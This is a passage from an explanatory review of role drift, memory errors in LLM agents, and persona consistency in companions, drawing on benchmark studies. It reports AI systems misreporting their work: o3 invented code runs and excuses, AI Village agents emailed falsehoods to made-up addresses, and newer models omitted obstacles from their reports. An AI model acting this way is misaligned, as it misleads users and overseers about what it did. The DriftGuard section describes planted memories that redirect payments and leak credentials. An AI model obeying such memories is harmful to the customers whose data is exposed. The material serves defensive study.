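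The formula also preserves only the difference that the role prompt makes, not the behaviour itself. In the example above, the role prompt changes the odds of "#1" against "Nepal" from 1:2 to 2:1, a factor of four. If training shifted the neutral odds to 1:40 and the role prompt still multiplied them by four, the odds under the role prompt would be 1:10. The module would almost always give away the answer, yet the penalty would be zero. This did not happen in either experiment, but developers still need direct tests such as the altered passages, because a low penalty does not prove that a module is performing its role.

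Like split-softmax, Role Anchor works only for developers who have access to the model itself.

### How often teams fail because of roles

Role violations are a small part of the failures recorded in teams of agents. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of seven multi-agent systems working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts read 150 of the records closely and developed MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 then labelled the whole collection. Its agreement with human experts had a kappa of 0.77.

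One of the 14 kinds of failure, "disobey role specification", made up 1.5 per cent of the total. Agents more often repeated finished steps (15.7 per cent), failed to notice that a task was complete (12.4 per cent) or ignored the task's requirements (11.8 per cent).

In ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company, the chief product officer violated its role by ending a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues changed the workflow to give the chief executive the final say over ending the conversation, which contributed to a 9.4 per cent increase in successful tasks. This fix did not depend on the product officer following its role any better.

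The figure of 1.5 per cent is far below the rates of echoing in simulated sales. One reason may be that these agents work towards a shared goal and mostly have technical jobs, which are close to the Assistant. Also, because MAST describes why tasks fail, it can miss drift that doesn't cause a failure, as when Cao and colleagues' Decomposer broke its role and made the final answer more likely to be correct. The 1.5 per cent is therefore better read as the share of failures with a visible role violation than as the frequency of role drift in teams.

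A taxonomy built from a small sample can also miss rare failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 specific types. A random sample of 200 runs contained about 92 per cent of these types, but finding nearly all of them took 2,000 runs. MAST's 150 records were probably enough to find the common failures.

Role violations may matter more when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists probing an environment as a failure in such teams and treats it as a more acute form of MAST's role violation.

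### Agents that rewrite their own identity

Some systems let an agent edit the description of its role. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave this ability to 25 agents in a simulated desert with too little water for everyone. All ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Their roles ranged from a helpful medic to a violent raider, and they could move, talk, trade, drink or attack.

Each agent had an original and a current profile, both listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The original was fixed. The current profile started as a copy, which the agent could revise when reflecting on its memories. Agents rated each new memory from 1 to 10 for importance, and reflection began when the ratings added up to a threshold. Both profiles appeared in the prompt at every turn, so the agent always had access to its original role.

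In nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. The most common theme was not deceiving themselves, with 27 boundaries. An exiled negotiator wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." A cult leader resolved not to use spiritual language to hide a desire for power.

A lower threshold produced more revisions. In separate 40-turn runs, five of the 25 agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. This mostly shows that agents revise more often when they have more opportunities to. At the two lower thresholds, the ruthless agents gained a net total of two boundaries that protected other people. Post-training may have moved them towards the Assistant's values, but Ng and colleagues did not run the same world without assigned personas, so they cannot separate this from the effect of the setting. The prompt may also have encouraged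 change. Each agent saw two versions of itself and had to say whether it should be different now, although the prompt included a note that most reflections change nothing.

Deaths limit the evidence further. In six of the nine runs, Hale, a water trader "constitutionally allergic to charity", died before reflecting. In another run, Hale survived long enough to revise its profile five times and finally described itself as capable of self-deception.

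The designers allowed these revisions, so a new profile is not role drift in itself. Ng and colleagues measured only the profiles and did not test whether behaviour changed with them. Hale completed no trades during the run in which it rewrote its identity five times.

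## How errors enter an agent's stored memory

In MICROVERSE, each agent read its current profile at every turn, so a mistake in the profile could affect everything the agent did afterwards. A mistake in a memory store about an ordinary fact, such as a customer's address or a user's health, carries the same risk. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, first published in November 2025 and revised in January 2026) tests for errors at separate steps between a conversation and a later answer.

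Most memory stores handle a fact in four steps:

1. In extraction, a language model reads the conversation and writes down facts as short notes, or memory points.
2. In updating, the system changes, merges or deletes notes when the conversation brings news.
3. In retrieval, a search picks out the notes that seem relevant to a question.
4. In answering, a model reads those notes and replies.

In one of HaluMem's examples, the assistant recalls that a user's health improved from "Below Normal" to "Good", and the user replies that it has since worsened to "Poor". The assistant can get this fact wrong at any of the four steps.

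During extraction, the system may fail to record new information or may distort it. In one example, a user had become fascinated by parrots and was reconsidering an earlier dislike of them, but the system recorded that the user dislikes parrots. Some false notes come from what the assistant says. One assistant mentioned the support of a user's friends Linda and Mark. The user thanked it and spoke of Linda and Joseph, but the system recorded Mark. An assistant's guess at a diagnosis could enter a user's record in the same way.

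If the system extracts new information correctly, it must then replace the old note. In the health example it did not, so the record still listed the user's health as "Good". A system can also add the new note and keep the old one, which leaves contradictory notes in the store.

Retrieval may then miss the right note. A question about the user's health matches the old note as closely as the new one, because both are about the same subject.

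Finally, the answer may be wrong. In the test, a user called Barbara had recently become a Senior Researcher, but when asked for her current job title, the system answered Lead Research Scientist. The answer alone does not show whether the system stored the wrong title, retrieved the wrong note or made up a title while answering.

### Scores at each step

Chen and colleagues invented 20 users and generated years of conversation between each user and an assistant. The shorter version, HaluMem-Medium, has about 160,000 tokens per user. HaluMem-Long adds unrelated questions about general knowledge and mathematics, which raises the average to just over a million tokens per user. Both versions contain the same 14,948 memory points and 3,467 questions. Human reviewers checked 700 of the sessions and found 95.7 per cent of the memory points and questions correct.

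The researchers tested several commercial and open-source memory systems after every session, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the share of memory points each system extracted, the share of changed facts it updated correctly, and the share of questions it answered correctly. The test could not measure extraction in Zep because Zep offers no way to list the notes from a session.

| System | Medium: extracted | Medium: updated | Medium: answered | Long: extracted | Long: updated | Long: answered |
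|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 28.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 35.3% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 33.6% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 81.9% | 65.3% | 64.4% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 17.0% | 53.8% |
| Zep | – | 47.3% | 55.5% | – | 37.4% | 50.2% |

MemOS, which several members of the HaluMem team helped to create, did best. It found more facts partly by writing far more notes, almost 72,000 on the Medium set, nearly five times the number of memory points. Its notes scored only 60 per cent for accuracy. The conversations also contained 2,648 planted falsehoods like the one about Mark, which the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. MemOS kept 45 per cent of these out of its store, while Memobase, which recorded few of the real facts, kept out 81 per cent.

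When an update failed, the system had nearly always missed the change, as in the health example. Wrong updates made up less than 2 per cent of the total for every system. Chen and colleagues mainly blame extraction, because a system cannot update a note that it never wrote. Retrieval may also be part of the problem. The test checked for each update in the ten notes that a search returned, so a correct note that the search did not find would probably count as missing.

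Systems from 2026 vary widely. *MemReader* (2026) describes a small model trained to choose between four actions: write a note now, hold incomplete information for later, search earlier notes, or ignore what it has read. It extracted 96.6 per cent of the memory points on HaluMem-Medium and got 94.6 per cent of the updates right. During its development, long reasoning before a note tended to add unsupported details, so the training penalised length. MemOS still gave more correct answers in the same comparison, so better notes alone did not guarantee better answers. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that updating remains its system's main weakness on HaluMem-Medium.

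### Why one end score cannot locate the fault

Most tests of memory score only the final answer. In HaluMem's notation, with E for extraction, U for updating, R for retrieval and A for the answering model, that answer is

notes = U(E(conversation))
answer = A(R(notes, question), question)

A wrong answer shows that at least one of these functions failed, but not which. The following invented figures illustrate the problem. In this example, every question needs all four functions and each fails independently of the others, so their success rates multiply.

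| Step | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 60% | 95% |
| Updating | 95% | 95% |
| Retrieval | 95% | 95% |
| Answering | 95% | 60% |
| **Correct answers** | **51%** | **51%** |

The two systems have the same end score but need different repairs. A perfect answering model would raise system A's score only to 54 per cent, whereas raising its extraction to 95 per cent would bring the score to 81 per cent. Small errors also compound. If four steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, the answer is correct in only 66 per cent of cases.

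The real HaluMem scores should not be multiplied this way, because the updating score already includes facts that extraction missed. Many questions also don't depend on every step. On the Long set, Mem0 extracted 3 per cent of the memory points but answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly. About 24 per cent of the questions are about things the user never mentioned, and the right response is to admit not knowing. A system with an empty store could get all of those right.

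An end score can also hide a failure in updating. According to *DeltaMem* (2026), a system called LightMem made only 7.4 per cent of the updates correctly on HaluMem but answered 58.4 per cent of the questions correctly. Zep made 47.3 per cent of the updates correctly but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Only 180 of the 3,467 questions test whether a system has kept up with a change. A developer who compared only the answers would choose LightMem over Zep, and LightMem would very probably keep recording the user's health as "Good".

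HaluMem does not score retrieval separately, but *SAGE* (2026) audits retrieval in one system, which stores memories as a network of linked notes. The store contained every note needed to answer the 763 HaluMem questions in the audit, but the ten notes passed to the answering model included at least one needed note for only 21.8 per cent of the questions, and every needed note for 6.4 per cent. Nearly all the needed notes were within two links of where the search began, so the main fault was in how the system ranked them.

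To isolate the answering step, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, gave Qwen3.5-9B the benchmark's own correct memory points. It answered 64.0 per cent of 1,438 questions correctly, compared with 47.8 per cent when it used notes retrieved in the style of MemOS. With the correct notes, it scored 77 per cent on questions with a false premise, but only 41 per cent on those that required combining several facts and 34 per cent on those that required applying a known preference to a new situation. The judge gave no partial credit, and a larger model might do better. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, attribute wrong answers like these, given despite correct notes, to asking a model to filter the evidence, resolve conflicts, set aside its prior knowledge and write the answer all at once.

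Fang and colleagues also trained the facts into the model's weights, so that it could answer without notes. This raised the score to 59.9 per cent, but the model gradually lost older facts and sometimes invented answers about things it had never been given. It learned to decline such questions only from examples of refusals in its training. Removing the written store therefore eliminates retrieval errors but makes invented memories harder to detect, because there is no note to inspect.

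### How repeated rewriting changes a memory

A correct note can also become wrong later, when a system summarises its own summaries. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, call this gradual change of meaning *semantic drift*. In their example, each rewrite looks like a reasonable summary of the one before. A user says "I like mild spicy food". The first rewrite drops "mild", a later one changes the preference to a love of very spicy food, and the agent eventually suggests ghost pepper wings.

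They propose to measure the drift after T rewrites as

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

Here M is the current memory, K is a true record, and E now stands for a model that converts text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A similarity of 0.92 would mean a drift of 0.08. Nobody has a perfect record of the truth, so in practice K would be a log of the original messages.

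Lam and colleagues did not test this measure, and it might work poorly on their own example. "Likes mild spicy food" and "loves very spicy food" share a subject and most of their meaning, so their embeddings could be close together even though the difference matters when choosing a meal. A harmless summary that leaves out half of a long conversation could be measured as greater drift.

In one experiment, repeated rewriting damaged a model's stored memory, although the memory held lessons about solving puzzles rather than facts about people. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 visual reasoning puzzles from the ARC-AGI set that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each problem. After ten rounds, it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it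 instead summarised all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved all 19.

The researchers then restricted what the model could do when it updated its lessons. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy on a larger set of puzzles after 400 steps.

| What the model could do with its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
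| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions, without writing lessons | 76.6% |

Banning rewrites improved accuracy by 7 points when the model could only add lessons, and by 21 when it could also delete them. Hiding the earlier lessons from the add-only version raised its accuracy by another 20 points, which suggests that mistakes in old lessons influence new ones even when the old lessons stay unchanged. No version that wrote lessons did as well as the original solutions, so some information was lost in the first summary.

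Newer models have the same problem to varying degrees. With full control over its memory, GPT-5.5 solved 80 per cent of the puzzles at its peak but only 68 per cent after 400 steps. Without memory, it solved 78 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58 per cent to 48 per cent, still above the 40 per cent it solved without memory.

Zhang and colleagues found that lessons often lost the conditions under which they applied, much as the food preference lost the word "mild". They recommend keeping the original records and summarising only when there is a reason to. But these records grow without limit, so a long-running agent will need some summaries.

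### Checks on what an agent writes and reads

Lam and colleagues propose a layer of software between the agent and its store, which they call *Stability and Safety-Governed Memory* (SSGM). It has three main controls:

- A check on writing compares each new note with a set of protected core facts and rejects the note if both cannot be true.
- A filter on reading removes notes that the user has no right to see, that come from an untrusted source, or that are too old.
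- A permanent log keeps the original messages, and the system regularly corrects its working notes against it.

They also give a mathematical argument for the log. If each rewrite adds at most ε of drift, the total after T rewrites could be as large as T × ε. If the system corrects its notes every N rewrites, the total stays near N × ε. With an ε of 0.001, 1,000 rewrites could produce a drift of 1, but correcting the notes every 20 rewrites would keep it to about 0.02. The argument assumes that each correction restores the notes almost completely, which is hard to do in practice.

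The check on writing can reject true updates and accept misleading ones. If "health is Good" is a protected fact, the check will reject the true report that health is now "Poor". Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a user who changes address. The check may also accept "likes spicy food" for a person who likes mild spices, because that person arguably does like spicy food.

The age filter has a similar weakness. It gives each note a weight

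w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the system last retrieved the note, and η and κ set how fast the weight falls. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a note that the system has not used for 60 days has a weight of 0.14. Each use restarts the clock, so a false note that comes up every day never expires, while a true note about a rare allergy may fade before anyone needs it.

Lam and colleagues proposed SSGM but built no working version, and they leave it to others to test whether its controls limit drift, prevent leaks between users and slow the agent down. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) tested a similar idea by training a system with a verifier that checks whether each update keeps valid notes, includes the new evidence and adds nothing unsupported. On HaluMem-Medium, the system made 46.8 per cent of the updates correctly. It had the lowest rate of missed updates in that comparison, so checking notes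 seems to help, but it still missed 48.6 per cent.

A log of original messages helps only if the agent consults it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), models had six memories and could check only a limited number of sources. They often followed an outdated constraint even though they could have looked up the record showing it had been withdrawn. Giving them a rule for choosing which memories to check restored accurate decisions.

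### When old facts are worse than none

The simplest way to avoid rewriting is an *append-only* store, which adds new notes and never changes or removes old ones. Generative agents, for instance, keep such a memory stream. But if the world changes, the old notes remain available and may outnumber the new ones.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) tested what happens when stored facts reverse. In the main test, an agent had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks. Over four phases of 40 tasks each, the right choice stayed the same, changed slightly, reversed completely, and then changed back. Nobody told the agent about the changes. A second test used real data files, and a third used a user's changing preferences. The table shows average success over 50 runs during the complete reversal.

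| Test | Append-only store | No memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| Choice of tool, with real files | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 13.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |

In all three tests, an agent with an append-only store did worse than an agent with no memory. Zhou and colleagues express the harm as a share of the success that an agent would have had without memory:

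pollution = (success without memory − success with memory) / success without memory

For the first test this is about 0.32, so the outdated notes cost the agent roughly a third of its successes.

TEPA, the system they propose, files each note under a key, such as "tool for this kind of file", and counts how often later evidence supports or contradicts it. With s supporting and f contradicting observations, a note's score is

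q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA *revokes* a note whose score falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. It moves the note to an archive, where people can inspect it but the agent's searches no longer find it. This rule alone would be slow, because a note with ten supporting observations scores 0.92 and would need 25 contradictions to fall below 0.3. TEPA therefore also revokes a note if fewer than 34 per cent of its recent outcomes were successes. With both rules, the agent failed an average of about two of the reversal's 40 tasks in the first two tests, mostly near the start of the reversal.

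TEPA's performance in the first test depended on revocation, without which it scored only 21.1 per cent. Replacing the old note after each new success did not help, because the outdated note kept the agent from finding the new right answer.

The design of the three tests favours TEPA. Fixed programs, not a language model, made the choices, so the results show what outdated notes do to an agent that follows them, not how often a language model would follow them. The tests also supplied the right key for each note. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20 per cent of the keys, TEPA's success rate fell from 95.0 to 77.7 per cent. In an ordinary conversation, a system would have to work out that "I can't manage the stairs any more" belongs under the same key as "health is Good". Over the whole preference test, the version of TEPA with extra checks prevented harm but did no better than an agent without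 memory.

A fourth test did use a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to answer questions about facts that had changed. TEPA got 89.0 per cent right, compared with 58.3 per cent for the append-only store, but a store that kept only the latest value for each key did just as well as TEPA. TEPA did worse than the append-only store on questions that required several linked facts (4 per cent against 8 per cent) and on very long histories (zero against 35 per cent). The evidence supports removing outdated facts when it is clear which fact replaces which, as with the user's health, but it does not support TEPA as a general solution.

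### Finding the memory behind an action

A retrieved memory can change what an agent does as well as what it says, including which tool it uses (memory-induced tool drift). When an agent has read several memories before a harmful action, the developer needs to know which one to correct. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, approached this as an experiment on cause and effect:

1. They save the agent's state just before an action.
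2. They let the agent continue as normal.
3. They return to the saved state and have a language model rewrite one retrieved memory, removing any suspicious instruction but keeping the harmless facts.
4. They let the agent continue from there and compare the two runs.
5. They do the same for each of the other memories and repeat every comparison three times.

The comparison shows whether rewriting the memory changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or made a failed task succeed. Rewriting a memory is a better test than deleting it, because deletion would also remove useful information, and that loss alone could change the action.

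In one example, an airline-booking agent retrieved five memories, including a suspicious-looking one that was harmless. Another memory looked routine but directed payments to an address that an attacker controlled, and only rewriting that memory stopped the agent from leaking the customer's login details.

Running every task again for each memory is too slow for a working agent. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model on the results to predict, before the agent acts, which memories would be harmful. The smaller model caught 55 to 73 per cent of the harmful memories in three benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and at a setting that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples, caught 40 to 56 per cent.

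Most flags can still be false alarms. In the hardest benchmark, about 4 per cent of the memories were harmful, so for every 1,000 memories this setting would flag about 23 harmful ones and about 96 harmless ones. A false alarm does limited damage because DriftGuard rewrites the memory and is meant to keep its useful content. In one test of the complete system, attackers had planted memories that stayed inactive until a certain topic came up. DriftGuard reduced the attack success rate from 77 to 3 per cent and raised the task completion rate from 12 to 56 per cent. It added about 1.5 seconds per task.

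All these tests used memories planted to mislead the agent. An honest mistake, such as the outdated health note, contains no suspicious instruction to remove, so DriftGuard might leave it unchanged. Testing one memory at a time can also miss errors repeated across notes. If two notes give the user's health as "Good", correcting either one alone may not change the agent's action, so both would seem harmless.

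## Invented experiences and forgotten shared history

A model also has to reply when its context window contains nothing about what someone has asked. It then answers from general knowledge or says what its assigned character would plausibly say. Marks and colleagues compare the Assistant to a character in a story that the model is writing. A novelist can invent a past that suits a character, and a model can do the same for a shopkeeper, as when Claudius recalled a conversation with a nonexistent employee.

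The right reply depends on what information is missing. A model playing a character from ancient Rome should not use knowledge the character would lack. An agent reporting on its work should claim only what its log records, and a companion should either recall what the user told it or admit that it cannot.

### Characters who know too much

*Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *character hallucination* for knowledge that does not fit a character's identity or era. In its example, a model playing an ancient Roman is asked to write Python code. The model should respond with confusion, but it may write the program instead.

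They trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. They made the training material in three steps:

1. They took a profile of the character, from Wikipedia where possible.
2. GPT-3.5 read part of the profile and listed scenes that had probably happened.
3. GPT-3.5 wrote out each scene as a script, with dialogue and the character's private thoughts.

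The researchers added a small set of *protective scenes*, in which someone keeps pressing the character about things it should not know and the character reacts with bewilderment. They then asked each character at least 130 interview questions. In the longer interviews, ChatGPT asked harsh questions and followed up on evasive answers.

Training on a few protective scenes was enough to make the characters say they didn't know the answer when asked new questions about things they shouldn't know. Shao and colleagues describe this as forgetting, but the models may have kept the knowledge and learned only when to withhold it. The models' general knowledge also continued to interfere with the characters' memories.

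The method also creates some false memories. Beethoven's profile records that his father taught him harshly, but GPT-3.5 invented the details of the lessons. A model trained to play Beethoven can therefore follow its training data correctly and still describe a lesson with invented details. This does no harm in a game, but a student could mistake it for biography.

A later benchmark, in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024), tests whether a model notices mistakes in the questions put to a character. It covers memories of events, relationships, attitudes and identity, and it separates two kinds of mistake:

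- An *unknown knowledge error* brings in something the character could not know, as when someone asks Beethoven about Python.
- A *known knowledge error* misstates something the character does know, as when someone asks Beethoven why his father was such a gentle teacher.

Models were poor at noticing either kind of error, and were worse with known knowledge errors. One likely reason is that a mention of Python stands out more in a conversation with Beethoven than a claim that his father was gentle. Protective scenes would not help with the claim about his father, because they teach a character to be ignorant, and here it has to contradict the user. Having the model reason about possible errors improved detection.

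Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested how well newer models can set aside modern knowledge. When playing a European scholar in the year 1500, models from four families accepted between 41 and 89 per cent of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with a baseline of 3 to 6 per cent. A role prompt can suppress a lot of modern knowledge, but at the low end of this range models still rejected more than half of these falsehoods.

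Ghosh also examined a direction in the models' activations that tracks whether a statement is true. When the models were given the scholar's role, the readings for these falsehoods moved towards "true". But removing the direction weakened the role's effect on the answers by at most 13 per cent, so the role must change the answers mostly through some other mechanism. Such readings therefore cannot show whether a model has adopted the scholar's beliefs or is only voicing them. Ghosh is more confident that the answers change than about how the change happens.

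### Reports of actions that never happened

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025, reports that o3 often claimed to have run code, including on its own MacBook Pro, although it had no tool for running code in these tests. When a user asked for a random prime number, o3 supplied one and explained how a Python program had supposedly checked it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 attributed the mistake to a copying error.

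Transluce suggested that o3 made things up partly because its earlier reasoning was missing. The software removed that reasoning from the context window after each reply. If a user asked how o3 had reached an answer, the model could no longer read the reasoning and had to either admit this or invent an explanation. Training that rewards correct final answers may give a model little practice in admitting such a gap. The missing reasoning explains an invented method better than an invented laptop, which sounds more like something a human programmer would say.

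Invented claims can also reach people outside the conversation. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in the AI Village, a project where several agents work towards shared goals. Four Claude models, from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. One goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool for this that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and the agents set out to promote it.

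Most of the agents' emails contained factual errors, hallucinations or possibly lies. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

Newer models can mislead by omission. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, OpenAI reports that in two of its tests these models were more likely to leave out an obstacle that had stopped their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex made such omissions much rarer. Even if every sentence in an agent's report is true, a reader who isn't told about the missing file will assume that the agent finished the job.

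Developers can check for both problems by comparing the agent's report with its log. Every action in the report should match a tool call, and checking this would have exposed o3's invented Python program. The report should also include every failed call that the agent didn't later fix, and checking this would catch the missing file. The comparison works only if the software writes the log, because an agent can invent entries in its own notes, as Claudius did.

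### Companions that lose the shared past

A companion agent talks with the same person for weeks or months. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ZifaMem* that people judge it by whether it remembers its own identity, the user's preferences and how the relationship has felt. It can fail at one of these and not at another. For example, it may stay as cheerful and teasing as ever but forget that the user's father has died.

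In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured persona and recall separately. Their test, ANCHOR, contains 2,008 synthetic conversations covering four models, 27 personas, nine interaction schedules and three memory settings.

- The identity test combines a 102-item questionnaire with judgments of individual turns. It measures whether the companion has kept its assigned role, boundaries, values and style.
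- The trajectory test asks 110 questions, drawn from 35 banks of conversations, about the course of the relationship.

No model reliably passed either test in any configuration. Accuracy on the trajectory test averaged 44.4 per cent. Recall of the user's emotional state was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

Even 44.4 per cent may overstate what the companions remembered, since some guesses are right. Suppose a companion remembers a share k of the answers and guesses among four options the rest of the time:

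accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 1/4

If every question had four options, an accuracy of 44.4 per cent would mean that the companions remembered only about a quarter of the answers (k of about 0.26). Accuracy at chance level would give a k of zero.

None of the memory settings consistently solved the problem, and neither did changing the model's context. HaluMem showed how a memory system can lose even a plain fact at several steps. A user's state is probably harder to store, because it changes from day to day and people often reveal it without stating it.

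### When the past matters

Measuring how often real users depend on a companion's memory requires real rather than synthetic conversations. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 27,218 messages from the conversations of ten people who had used a companion app for 36 to 120 days and agreed to release their data. In a random sample of the users' messages, only 3.4 per cent needed anything from outside the current thread. At that rate, someone who sends 50 messages a day would need the older history once or twice a day.

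A forgetful companion can therefore seem attentive most of the time. When the past did matter, the oldest message needed was a median of 2,157 messages back. The need also varied from person to person. Three of the ten people never referred to older history in the messages tested, and two others accounted for 73 per cent of all the messages.

This makes average scores for finding memories misleading. The most recent messages included a needed one in 95.9 per cent of cases overall, but in only 2.2 per cent of cases where the reply depended on a distant message. A keyword search found a distant message in 24.8 per cent of cases.

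Behnam and colleagues also tested 554 messages that did not require recalling the past, most of which opened a new session. The table shows how often the model brought up the past anyway.

| History given to the model | Replies that brought up the past |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Messages selected for this reply | 29.2% |
| Ten messages, not selected for this reply | 60.8% |

Supplying a record made the models bring up the past when nothing called for it, but an empty record did not by itself make them invent a shared past. The models also used ten earlier messages 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the researchers called them "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat".

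However, none of these 554 messages pressed the model to remember anything. A question such as "Do you remember what I told you about my brother?" may lead the model to invent an answer if it has no record of that conversation. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) tests this more directly by requiring a character to reject an event that never occurred. It also tests whether the character confuses two similar experiences or attributes a conversation to the wrong person.

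A companion could avoid irrelevant memories by searching only when a message needs older history, but it would have to recognise those messages. A model given each message and the three before it found only 6 of the 40 that needed older history, and wrongly flagged 40 others. Searching every time did not improve replies, which scored 1.426 on a scale from 0 to 2 with ten messages from a keyword search and 1.431 with no context.

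For 167 messages where a good reply used older material, supplying exactly that material raised the score by 0.455 compared with supplying the last three messages.

Companions may also read things into a user's history. Three agent systems, running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, read each person's entire history and described their character and ways of thinking. The systems recovered 86 to 89 per cent of the details in the reference description, but for every 100 details they got right, they added 70 to 80 that were not in the reference. In one of Behnam and colleagues' examples, a companion acts on such a mistake and congratulates a user on a job the user was unsure about.

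Some of the extra details could be true, because language models wrote the reference descriptions and people then reviewed them. But a companion that acts on these details would treat guesses about a person as things the person had told it.

### Why questionnaires and conversations disagree

In ANCHOR, a companion's questionnaire scores did not agree with judgments of its turns. The questionnaire results also varied with the model, the aspect of the persona and the evaluator.

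The two methods test different things. A questionnaire asks about the persona directly, and a model can find many of the answers in its role description. A message about a bad day at work doesn't mention the persona, so the companion may reply like the default Assistant. Leins and colleagues' group had also seen results differ between the two methods in earlier work.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence for this explanation in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They compared 11 models' self-reports with their behaviour in four tasks. Giving a model a persona made its self-reports more stable but did not make its behaviour match them. A companion could score well on a questionnaire for the same reason.

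How well an agent's answers match its behaviour also depends on the kind of question. Kocielnik and colleagues compared questions about the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, with questions about the intention to take a specific action. Within one conversation, answers about intentions matched behaviour as closely as they do in people, but Big Five answers did not. Across separate conversations, even answers about intentions did not match behaviour that depends on context. A developer who wants to know whether a companion will refuse to give medical advice should therefore ask it about medical advice rather than about how conscientious it is, and also test it with a user who wants a diagnosis.

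Different judgments of behaviour can lead to different conclusions. In tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, ratings of the character fell further during ordinary tasks than in interviews, which suggests that interviews help preserve a role. But the quality of answers to role-specific instructions fell by about the same amount in both.

The choice of evaluator can matter even more. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), several coders judged whether agents still identified with an assigned persona. Depending on the coder, between 6 and all 17 of one group's replies counted as identifying with it. The agents typically claimed the persona while also acknowledging the underlying model, and the coders disagreed about whether such replies should count. Under a stricter rule that accepted only replies that did not name the model, none counted. The study also found that a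 conversation could seem to recover without the agent regaining its assigned identity.

For these reasons, a single persona score says little unless it comes with the method and the evaluator. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) proposes to compare three kinds of evidence about the same six personality traits:

1. The model answers an 18-item questionnaire five times, with the items in a different order each time. The median score for each trait becomes the reference.
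2. It chooses what to do in a series of scenarios.
3. It writes free answers to 18 prompts, and a model judge scores each one three times.

The consistency score is the correlation (r) between the six questionnaire scores and the six scores from either the scenarios or the free answers. Agreement in both comparisons is less likely to come from the question format alone.

But a correlation compares only the pattern of the scores and ignores their overall level. Suppose the questionnaire gives 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 for the six traits, and the free answers give 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every trait is two points weaker in the free answers. This is a serious gap when testing for drift, because a fading persona could weaken every trait in this way. Reporting the average difference between the scores alongside the correlation would reveal the drop.

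## How the wording of a prompt changes the agent

A developer can change an agent's role by editing its prompt, but the edit may also change other behaviour unintentionally. Prompts cause three separate problems: prompt sensitivity, prompt overfitting and *over-application*, which is the use of a detail from the prompt or from memory where it does not belong.

Simple differences between scores measure sensitivity and overfitting:

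sensitivity = highest score − lowest score, across prompts with the same meaning

overfitting = score on tuning scenarios − score on new scenarios, with the same prompt

Suppose a developer tunes a hotel agent's prompt on 100 guest requests. A colleague then rewords the prompt twice, and they test all three versions on the old requests and on 100 new ones of similar difficulty. The table gives invented scores.

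| Prompt | Old requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 92 | 74 |
| First rewording | 88 | 75 |
| Second rewording | 81 | 71 |

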